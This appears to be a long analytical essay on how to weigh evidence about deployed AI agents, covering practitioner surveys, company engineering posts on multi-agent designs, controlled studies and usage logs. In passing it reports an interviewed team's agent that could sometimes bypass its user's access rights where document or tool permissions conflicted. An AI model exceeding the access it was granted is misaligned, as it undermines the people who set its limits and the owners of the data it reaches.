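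The survey had 47 questions. The researchers advertised it at a Berkeley conference on agents, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media. Almost every question was optional, and only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached, including the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot.

Most of the agents had little freedom. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had set the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide only how to complete each task. One of the 20 agents explored without such limits, and its team allowed this only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the live system.

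The paper's abstract gives three percentages that other writers are likely to quote, and each has a different denominator. The survey counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows how much each figure could vary by chance if the respondents were a random sample, which they were not.

| Finding | Who answered | Count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a user's input (68%) | Survey respondents | 41 of 60 | 56% to 79% |
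| The team uses ready-made models without further training (70%) | Interviewed teams | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| People check the agent's output (74%) | Survey respondents | 23 of 31 | 57% to 86% |

The evaluation question was in an optional second part of the survey, which is probably why only 31 of the 86 respondents answered it. People who continue to an optional part may be prouder of their systems than those who stop.

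### What the questions asked

The abstract says that 74% of the agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey asked respondents to select every method they used. A team that runs thousands of automatic checks a day and has an expert read a few answers a month would count toward the 74%. About half of the respondents also used a language model to judge the agent's output. The interviews support the word "primarily" better, because every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results.

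The figure for ten steps has a similar problem. The question was how many steps the agent can take "until user input is required", with a user defined as a person or other software. An agent that answers a question in four steps and then waits for the next question would be counted the same as one that stops after four steps for approval. The 68% therefore shows that most of these agents worked in short runs, but not how often a person supervised them. Some interviewed teams did describe setting deliberate limits because the agent's planning was unpredictable or long runs took too much time.

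### One study, two answers about frameworks

An agent framework is a software library that provides the loop, the connections to tools and other common parts of an agent. In the survey, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used one, but only 3 of the 20 teams in the interviews did. The rest had written their own software.

Pan and colleagues rely on the interviews for their headline finding that production agents tend to use custom software. The survey results suggest the opposite, although fewer than 30 people answered that question. If the interviewees and survey respondents came from the same population, a gap this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time.

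The survey and the interviews probably covered different kinds of teams. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams belonged to large or well-established organisations, which can afford to write their own software and sometimes forbid outside libraries. The survey reached people through a course and public events, where newer teams may be more common. The agents' users differed too. The organisation's own employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents but only 5 of the 20 agents in the interviews.

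So the share of production agents that use a framework could be 15%, 61% or something else. To estimate it, researchers would need a sample that represents all production agents, and nobody has a list of them to draw from. Software engineering researchers have long had the same problem. *Worse Than Spam*, a 2017 paper on recruiting programmers for surveys, explains that researchers often survey whoever is available because they have no list of programmers, so they can't control how representative the sample is. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models, also recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences.

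A random sample drawn from a skewed list will be skewed too. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) found that few studies in the field sample at random, and that some of those that do use plainly biased lists. It argues that a carefully chosen sample can represent a population better than a random one. Pan and colleagues tried to vary industry, size and location, but most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas.

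### Missing failures and older models

Company policies determined which teams could give interviews. A company embarrassed by its agent would have had good reason to refuse, even if promised anonymity.

The main analysis also leaves out agents that never reached users. This suits a study of how deployed agents work, but it makes it hard to learn why they succeeded. If 70% of successful teams used ready-made models, but 70% of the teams that gave up did too, that choice wouldn't explain the success. The researchers did compare deployed agents with the full set of responses, which includes prototypes and research projects, and found that the deployed agents ran fewer steps on their own. That fits their view that teams restrict agents to make them reliable. But many of the other agents were unfinished or never meant for production, so the comparison doesn't show how successful deployments differ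 from failed ones. Estimating how many deployments fail, as the often-repeated 95% figure does, would also require a sample that includes the failures.

Selection also affects what people think of agents. Among respondents who had compared their agent with another solution, 83% (probably 10 out of 12) preferred the agent. All of these respondents had helped build an agent that was in use.

The age of the models also limits this evidence. Ten of the interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were leading models in mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. If teams restricted their agents to a few steps because those models made too many mistakes, they may now allow more.

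Other findings are useful without percentages. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent that had worked well. A single credible case is enough to show that this happens and to give other teams a reason to test an upgrade before they switch. Several teams said they avoided further training partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. That reason will apply as long as developers keep replacing models. Only a population sample could show how many teams share it, or which industries use agents most.

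### What the researchers added

ICML lists this peer-reviewed paper among its talks, under *Oral 6B Agentic Systems*, but the paper's data are practitioner reports, which many readers would rank far lower as evidence if they appeared on a blog.

The interviews have some advantages over 20 separate blog posts. A blogger who doesn't mention benchmarks may have none or may have been writing about something else. The interviewers worked from a common list of 11 topics, with evaluation near the top, so they could report that 15 of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark. They covered the last few topics, including costs, only if time allowed, so a team that didn't mention those may not have been asked.

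Anonymity probably made the teams more candid. One had given its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but admitted that the agent could sometimes bypass them when documents or tools had conflicting permissions. Few companies would publish that under their own name, and a team has little reason to invent it. But anonymity also makes an account harder to check. The paper adds to this difficulty by merging similar cases, so its list describes 17 systems instead of 20.

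Several people coded each interview, which reduced the risk that one person's expectations would shape the results. The interviewers had no ties to the companies they interviewed. The project received gifts from companies that sell AI products and services, including Amazon, Google and IBM, but these companies' commercial interests don't obviously explain the finding that agents in production are simple and need a lot of checking.

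None of this corrects a team's mistaken belief about its own system. If an engineer says an agent works ten times as fast as a person, three researchers can agree on how to classify the statement even if no one has timed the agent.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 people how much AI had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR had said in February that such self-reports are hard to interpret, but hoped that carefully chosen questions would help.

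The survey measured speed and value separately. Speed was based on how long tasks take with and without AI, and value on how much more useful a person's work has become. The answers can differ a lot because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person is 3.9 times as fast by this measure, but the value of their work has barely changed if the website hardly matters.

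Respondents reported a median speedup of 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of those questions should have given matching answers, since someone who would need two months to do a month's work without AI would also produce half as much value in a month without it. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people found the questions hard.

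METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew that participants in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR leans towards that explanation, but also considers that its staff may have become too sceptical or may do different work.

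METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match what it knew of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

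The sample adds to the uncertainty. Many participants came from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and METR's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most. About 70% of participants were paid. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses for poor quality, but about two-thirds of responses triggered at least one of its checks for odd or contradictory answers.

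Despite these problems, METR considers averages this high plausible. Earlier experiments found smaller gains than surveys did, but most tested older tools, so the difference does not show how much surveys exaggerate.

Agreement among respondents also offers little reassurance. Looking back to March 2025, they put the median gain in value at 1.3 times. METR notes that this matches what participants in its trial, which took place around then, believed about their speed, although AI had slowed them down. If people would report a gain whether or not there was one, their reports are weak evidence of a gain (a likelihood ratio close to 1), however many people agree.

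METR suggests that AI companies should ask managers or productivity researchers instead, because they may have a broader view. A manager can compare several people's output over time, but may also have approved the spending on AI and want it to look worthwhile. METR's stronger idea is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay.

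### What people can report accurately

People who run an agent can usually say which model it uses, whether it needs approval to change a record, and what went wrong last week, because they made those choices or saw those events. They can often check the settings or logs before they answer. They may leave out failures that nobody noticed, but they are unlikely to be wrong about a major outage.

Even simple survey questions need careful wording. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven software teams, asked what actions respondents' agents could carry out. On one form, 32 of 33 people chose at least one action, such as editing files or running commands. Ten people answered a different form about execution and human control. One said that the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act and four were unsure. The first form covered which actions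 an agent can take, while the second also covered whether it needs approval to act, so a summary that reports both as "autonomy" would mislead readers.

People are much worse at judging how often they do something. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% of participants did so when given the task. Both studies concerned personal use of AI. An engineer should do better with a monitoring dashboard, but might not when answering from memory.

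Self-report is also the natural way to learn about opinions and feelings. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, concludes that questionnaires are still useful for subjective matters such as confidence, but that their scores should not be treated as proof of skill. Similarly, a survey can show that a team trusts its agent, but not whether that trust is justified.

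A team's reasons for its decisions are harder to classify, because the team knows things that no log records but may also prefer a flattering explanation. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams choose simple methods "not from lack of sophistication" but because these methods are reliable and quick to develop. That may well be true, and the teams gave specific technical reasons. But an engineer who chose a simple method because nobody on the team knew how to train a model would be unlikely to say so in an interview. The researchers are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could at least show whether the simple agents are as reliable as their teams believe.

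## Engineering posts by those who build agents

Engineering posts and research papers have both addressed whether to split a task among several agents, so we can compare them directly on this question. In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave apparently opposite answers on consecutive days.

In a multi-agent system, each agent runs its own loop and has its own context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Together, several agents can read more material than one, but each sees only part of the work.

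### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's connected files. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context window, because the window cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, often three to five at once, and assigns each a part of the question. The subagents search in parallel, assess what they find and report back. The lead agent creates more subagents if necessary. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

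One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent searched step by step and failed, while the multi-agent system divided up the work and found the answer. The task is easy to divide because nobody needs to know one company's directors to look up another's.

On an internal test of research tasks, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. The post gives neither the two scores nor the number of tasks. If the scores were percentages, the single agent can't have scored above 53%, but the improvement could have been from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

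Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, and may have done better simply because it read and wrote more. Anthropic largely accepts this explanation, saying that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The post doesn't report a test that gave a single agent the same number of tokens, which would show how much dividing the work added.

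The post also reports that early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave a short instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by making the lead agent write more detailed instructions and by setting rules for effort, such as one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. Human testers noticed that the agents tended to choose websites written to rank well in search engines over better sources, a problem the automatic tests had missed.

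Anthropic limited its recommendation of multi-agent systems, writing that they were a poor fit "today" for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It gave most coding as an example.

Willison (2025) had been sceptical of multi-agent systems but wrote the next day that this detailed description had convinced him. The detail is strong evidence that Anthropic built the system and ran into these problems, but much weaker evidence for the 90.2% figure.

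### Cognition's case against

A day before Anthropic's post, Yan (2025) had advised programmers against multi-agent designs in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*. Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

Yan imagines an agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves incorrectly. Giving both subagents the full history of the task would help them understand it, but they might still choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and those decisions can conflict when agents work at the same time.

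He therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in order. For tasks too long for one context window, he suggested adding a second model to condense the history, and said Cognition had trained a small model for this purpose.

The game is a hypothetical example, and the post contains no measurements. It does report that in 2024 many coding agents, including Devin, had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because it misread slight ambiguities in the description. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both jobs. This supports Yan's claim that information gets lost when one model hands work to another, but it provides little evidence about agents working in parallel.

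Yan was less critical of the subagents in Claude Code, which at the time worked one by one and mostly answered questions instead of writing code. But he warned that running several in parallel might produce conflicting answers. Anthropic's research system ran its subagents in parallel, so the two companies did disagree, even though one focused mainly on research and the other on coding.

### What the companies did next

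In September 2025 Cognition still held this position. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. By April 2026 Yan had partly changed his mind. He says in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition now uses several agents, but that they work best when only one writes and the others contribute advice or criticism.

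In one such arrangement, Devin writes code and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan reports that this works best if the reviewer starts with none of the first agent's context, although his earlier post told programmers to share as much context as possible. His reasons are that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question a bad one.

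The post gives a figure of two bugs per pull request, but not how many bugs Devin would have found if Cognition had told it to check its own work, or how many of the reviewer's warnings were false alarms. It therefore shows that a second agent can find mistakes, but doesn't measure how much the team gained by using one.

In another experiment that fell short, Cognition let its small, fast model SWE-1.5 call a stronger one whenever a problem seemed difficult. SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to call it and at writing useful requests. The same arrangement worked better between two leading models, although Yan gives no figures for that either.

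Devin can now also act as a manager that divides a large task among other Devins. If those Devins write code at the same time, this seems to conflict with Yan's summary that "writes stay single-threaded". He still considers unstructured groups of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction".

According to Yan, Anthropic has since used large numbers of agents to write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. Anthropic had called coding a poor fit for this approach the year before, but Yan points out that a compiler has a simple test of success that most software lacks. He also says that Anthropic began testing a feature that lets its smaller models consult larger ones.

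Yan now writes that both companies' posts of June 2025 reached similar conclusions about agents that only read. That makes his first post sound more favourable to running them in parallel than it was, since it warned against doing so even with question-answering agents.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

The first major paper on the question, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), appeared three months before the two posts. It examined traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did and said to each other. The first version covered five multi-agent frameworks and more than 150 tasks. A later one covered seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks, and the version on the NeurIPS site describes a collection of over 1,600 traces.

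The researchers found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first is problems with the specification, such as unclear roles or instructions. The second is misalignment between agents, for example when one ignores what another has told it. The third is verification failures, when the system stops without properly checking the result. The semiconductor searches at Anthropic would fit the first two groups, and Yan's Flappy Bird example belongs in the second.

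To check that others could apply these categories, the researchers had annotators label the same traces separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. A language model then labelled the larger collection and agreed less closely with people, with a kappa of 0.77.

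High agreement shows that different people can recognise the same failures, which no single company's post can establish. It doesn't show that using several agents caused those failures. A single agent can also misread an instruction or stop too early, and traces from teams of agents don't show how often one agent would have failed at the same tasks. The frameworks were also open-source projects running older models, not products in daily use.

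*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies messages between agents only in runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication failures occur in successful runs. It also calls for further validation with deployed agents.

### One agent or several, on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) reported a controlled experiment that compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers. A centralised team has a lead agent, as Anthropic's research system does. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team combines a lead agent with some direct discussion among the agents.

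The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same within each benchmark. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Benchmark and type of work | Single agent | Best team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
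|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

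The traces suggest why the results varied so much. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. On the finance tasks, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings.

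Kim and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task matters more than the number of agents. The type of task also explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two posts. Teams of agents did best when the parts were independent, as in Anthropic's search for board members, and did badly when each step depended on the last. On coding, no team beat the single agent on average. Anthropic had warned about shared context and dependencies six months earlier. Yan had described how dependent work goes wrong, but applied his advice to agents in general.

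The coding result is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and the uncertainty for a single model and design was typically about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces that uncertainty, but a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper also proposes that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold predicted most results on the two smaller benchmarks, but on WorkBench the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded at 63%. The statistical support is also thin. The study used only six benchmarks, and the effect used to derive the threshold was no longer clear when the researchers treated all results from one benchmark as related. A practitioner would do better to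 ask whether the parts of a task are independent than to rely on the 45% threshold.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a team makes better use of a fixed token budget than a single agent, whereas Anthropic tested whether a team can do better by using more tokens. On web research, the benchmark closest to Anthropic's system, Kim and colleagues' centralised teams gained only 0.2% over a single agent. This makes it more likely that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from the additional tokens, though the tests and models differed. But their experiment allowed an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so it probably did little to test the advantage Anthropic stressed, that a team can handle more material than fits in one context window. A company with a valuable question and plenty of money might reasonably give more weight to Anthropic's result.

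The experiment also doesn't rule out better designs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), an October preprint, attributes the disappointing results of larger teams to agents reading too many of each other's messages. In its system, agents publish their findings in a shared store and don't wait for each other. The paper reports that, with a small model, performance improved up to 128 agents, and that adding an agent that always failed barely affected the score. Others have had little time to test this result, but it is a reason to treat the earlier losses as specific to the designs tested.

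### A review of 74 papers and 40 grey sources

Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two bodies of writing in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, the multivocal review of teams of coding agents mentioned earlier. The researchers, at Tampere University in Finland, began with 1,874 papers and 482 grey sources. They kept 74 peer-reviewed papers and 40 grey sources, of which 17 were blog posts and 12 were preprints. They have submitted the review to a journal.

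Rasheed and colleagues judged papers and grey sources by different checklists. The nine questions for papers covered study design, data and analysis, among other things. The twelve for grey sources began with the publisher's reputation and the author's employer and experience. Others covered references, bias, supporting data and whether anyone controlled what the outlet published. Blogs scored zero on outlet control, in keeping with the tiers of grey literature. Grey sources with an average score below 0.5 were excluded.

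That was a lenient test. If all twelve answers count equally, a company could score zero for publishing on a blog, having a strong interest in the result and offering no data, and still average 0.75. The checklist had no question about whether the source compared its system with anything. It removed two of the 39 grey sources that had passed the earlier steps, and a further search added three.

The papers and the grey sources differed in several ways.

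| | Peer-reviewed papers (74) | Grey sources (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest year | 2024, with 42 papers | 2025, with 34 sources |
| Used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems | 24 | 5 |
| Used SWE-bench | 6 | None |
| Used GPT-3.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Used a version of Claude | 5 | 4 |

The difference in years partly reflects the search, which stopped in June 2025 for papers but continued until September for grey sources. Still, the papers relied more on older models. They also used benchmarks more often, but mainly HumanEval, which has little in common with production work. An agent can solve a HumanEval problem without exploring a project or responding to what it finds there. Kim and colleagues point out that teams of agents improve steadily on such problems as they grow, because voting corrects individual mistakes, but that this pattern does not hold when agents have to interact with their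 surroundings. A reader who counted the reviewed papers in favour of multi-agent coding could therefore be counting results on the kind of problem that suits teams best.

The review also lists 57% of its sources as coming from academia and 35% from industry. These figures match a count that classes all grey sources, including preprints, as industrial and the 11 peer-reviewed papers by industry authors as academic, so they seem to describe where people published rather than where they worked.

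### What a post can and can't establish

An engineering post can establish that something happened, such as an agent creating 50 subagents for a simple question. It can also explain how a failure happened, because the engineers could read the traces and see which instruction a subagent had misunderstood. And it can record what a team tried and dropped, which papers seldom do. Yan's remarks on SWE-1.5 could save another company months of work, and they deserve extra weight because they are an admission against Cognition's interest.

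Without a control, however, a post can't show that a design caused a good result. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, a reply to Cognition from another vendor, credits the Cosine product's 72% score on a coding benchmark to its ability to delegate work among agents. But the score also reflects the product's model, prompts and tools, and only a single-agent version doing the same work would show what delegation added. Cosine also cites Anthropic's multi-agent system in support, although Anthropic had warned that most coding was a poor fit for such systems.

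Posts can't show success rates either, because companies seldom write about projects they abandoned. Suppose 100 teams try to split their coding work among agents, and 30 succeed. If 15 of the successful teams write a post but only 4 of the other 70 do, then 15 of the 19 posts, or 79%, will describe a success. Even if every post were accurate, someone who read all 19 would badly overestimate the actual success rate of 30%.

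Four features make a post more informative, and the posts by Anthropic and Cognition have them to different degrees.

| Feature | Anthropic, June 2025 | Yan, June 2025 | Yan, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with a base | A gain of 90.2%, without the scores or the number of tasks | None | Two bugs per pull request, without the number of pull requests |
| A stated comparison | A single agent, probably with fewer tokens | None | None for the reviewing agent |
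| Traces or code | Example prompts that others can use | Diagrams only | Descriptions of how the agents work together |
| Named failures | 50 subagents for a simple question; duplicated searches | Small models that misread edits | SWE-1.5 not knowing when to ask for help |

When a post gives the number of attempts behind a result, readers can judge how far chance could explain it. A gain from 6 to 16 successes out of 20 would be hard to attribute to luck. A gain from 1 to 2 could easily be luck, even though a headline could call it a 100% improvement. A comparison matters most for claims about cause, and the post should state whether both sides had the same model and budget. Traces or code let outsiders look for another explanation or repeat the test on their own work.

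Posts are also more useful when they describe specific failures instead of vague "challenges along the way." These details show where a design is likely to break, and they suggest that the author was willing to report bad news.

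## Usage records from deployed agents

Usage records are the logs that a company keeps of what deployed agents and their users did, such as each request, each tool call, how long it took and whether the user stopped the agent. They avoid a problem with posts by engineers, who choose which runs to describe, and a problem with surveys, whose respondents often rely on memory.

No single company has the full record. A developer sees only the requests that reach its model, while a deployer can also see what its own users did afterwards. If an agent drafts a refund and a clerk cancels it an hour later, the developer may have a record of the draft but not the cancellation. GitHub stores the code that people and agents produce, but not most of the conversations behind it.

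### How logs become findings

Nobody can read millions of sessions, and many are private, so Anthropic analyses them with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). Each step of the analysis can introduce its own kind of error.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Analysts draw conversations or single actions at random | The sample may leave out some customers or overcount busy agents |
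| Summarising | A model notes what each user wanted and omits private details | The model may miss sarcasm or invent a detail |
| Grouping | Software puts similar summaries together | Unusual conversations may end up in a group that doesn't fit them |
| Labelling | A model reads examples from each group and writes a title | A broad title may hide an important subtopic |
| Filtering | Clio drops small groups and any description with private details | Rare uses disappear |

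The first Clio study left out business customers. Clio also filters out small groups of chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak through Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a serious failure that happened to three customers would not appear in the results.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably messier, and even 94% accuracy can badly distort the figure for something rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions are risky and a model labels 94% of each kind correctly. It would flag 94 of the 100 risky sessions and 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the company would report that 6.9% were risky. If the true share doubled to 2%, the reported share would rise only to 7.8%.

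Counts and times taken directly from the logs don't have this problem, so it helps to know which figures depend on a model's judgment.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines two sets of records. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link them into sessions. The other set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

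| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Claude Code: turn length that only 1 in 1,000 turns exceeds | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025; over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Claude Code: sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | About 20% among newer users; over 40% by a user's 750th session |
| Claude Code: turns that the user interrupts | 5% among new users; about 9% among experienced ones |
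| API: tool calls with some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| API: tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

The Claude Code figures in the table come from logged events, but the API figures depend on Claude's judgement. When Anthropic checked, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. Anthropic also could not always distinguish real work from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

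The sample of tool calls gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If one coding agent makes 100 calls and ten customer-service agents make two each, the coding agent makes 83% of the calls, though it is only one of eleven agents. Anthropic's finding that software engineering makes up nearly half of tool calls therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of agents write software.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code is working on its own for longer, but the increase is limited to the longest turns. Turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th. Even the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. Anthropic points out that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have become more trusting or attempted larger tasks, and the product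 also improved. The logs show only the combined effect of these changes.

Anthropic also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, so short turns are almost no evidence of unused ability, and Anthropic warns against comparing METR's estimate directly with turn length. Its internal records are more relevant. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are unusually expert users.

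The cause of the rise in automatic approval, which Anthropic interprets as growing trust, is similarly uncertain. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to approve everything from the start. Following the same people over time would help separate this selection effect from a real change in behaviour.

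### Ten steps and 45 minutes

Pan and colleagues found that 68% of surveyed production agents run at most ten steps before they need a user's input. This is compatible with Claude Code's 45-minute turns, because the survey counted systems while Anthropic counted turns within one product. Claude Code would be a single entry in a survey of systems, however many people used it.

Suppose 99 companies each run one agent with a ten-step limit, and one more company runs a coding agent that has no limit and does half of all the work. It would then be correct to report both that 99% of the agents stop within ten steps and that half of the work comes from an agent with no step limit.

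The typical Claude Code turn may also involve few actions. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that a prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A few long turns can raise the average well above the typical turn. For example, if 95% of prompts led to five actions and 5% led to 100, the average would be just under ten.

The two studies also measured different things. The survey covered the maximum number of steps an agent could take, while the logs recorded how long it actually ran. The survey would better show a company planning an insurance agent how similar teams work, but the logs would be more useful to a company buying a coding agent.

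### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records the company supplied, which cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

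The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers measured how each programmer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer began using AI and then continued to grow with use.

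The programmers decided when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even this comparison can't fully establish the cause. For example, someone might start using AI in the same month they start a busy project. The average increase after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. He et al. argue that the methods behind those estimates understate an effect that grows over time. It seems fairly secure that the effect is positive, but its size is still uncertain.

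Two rough signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

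Earlier, a merge usually meant that a colleague had at least looked at the code. By the end, almost a third of the pull requests had no review, so the merge rate became a weaker sign of quality. Reversals are more informative because they happen after the merge, but they miss unnoticed defects and code that works but is hard to maintain. A sudden collapse in quality is therefore unlikely given these records, but they don't rule out a slow decline.

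The researchers also checked whether programmers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes both increased faster than pull requests overall. The increase in bug fixes could mean that programmers were fixing old faults or that the new code had more faults, and the researchers could not tell which from the company's records. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

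He and colleagues treat the result as closer to an upper limit than an industry average, because the company did not cap AI spending and had many new projects, where the gain was largest. In code projects created before 2022, the increase was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

### More code than software

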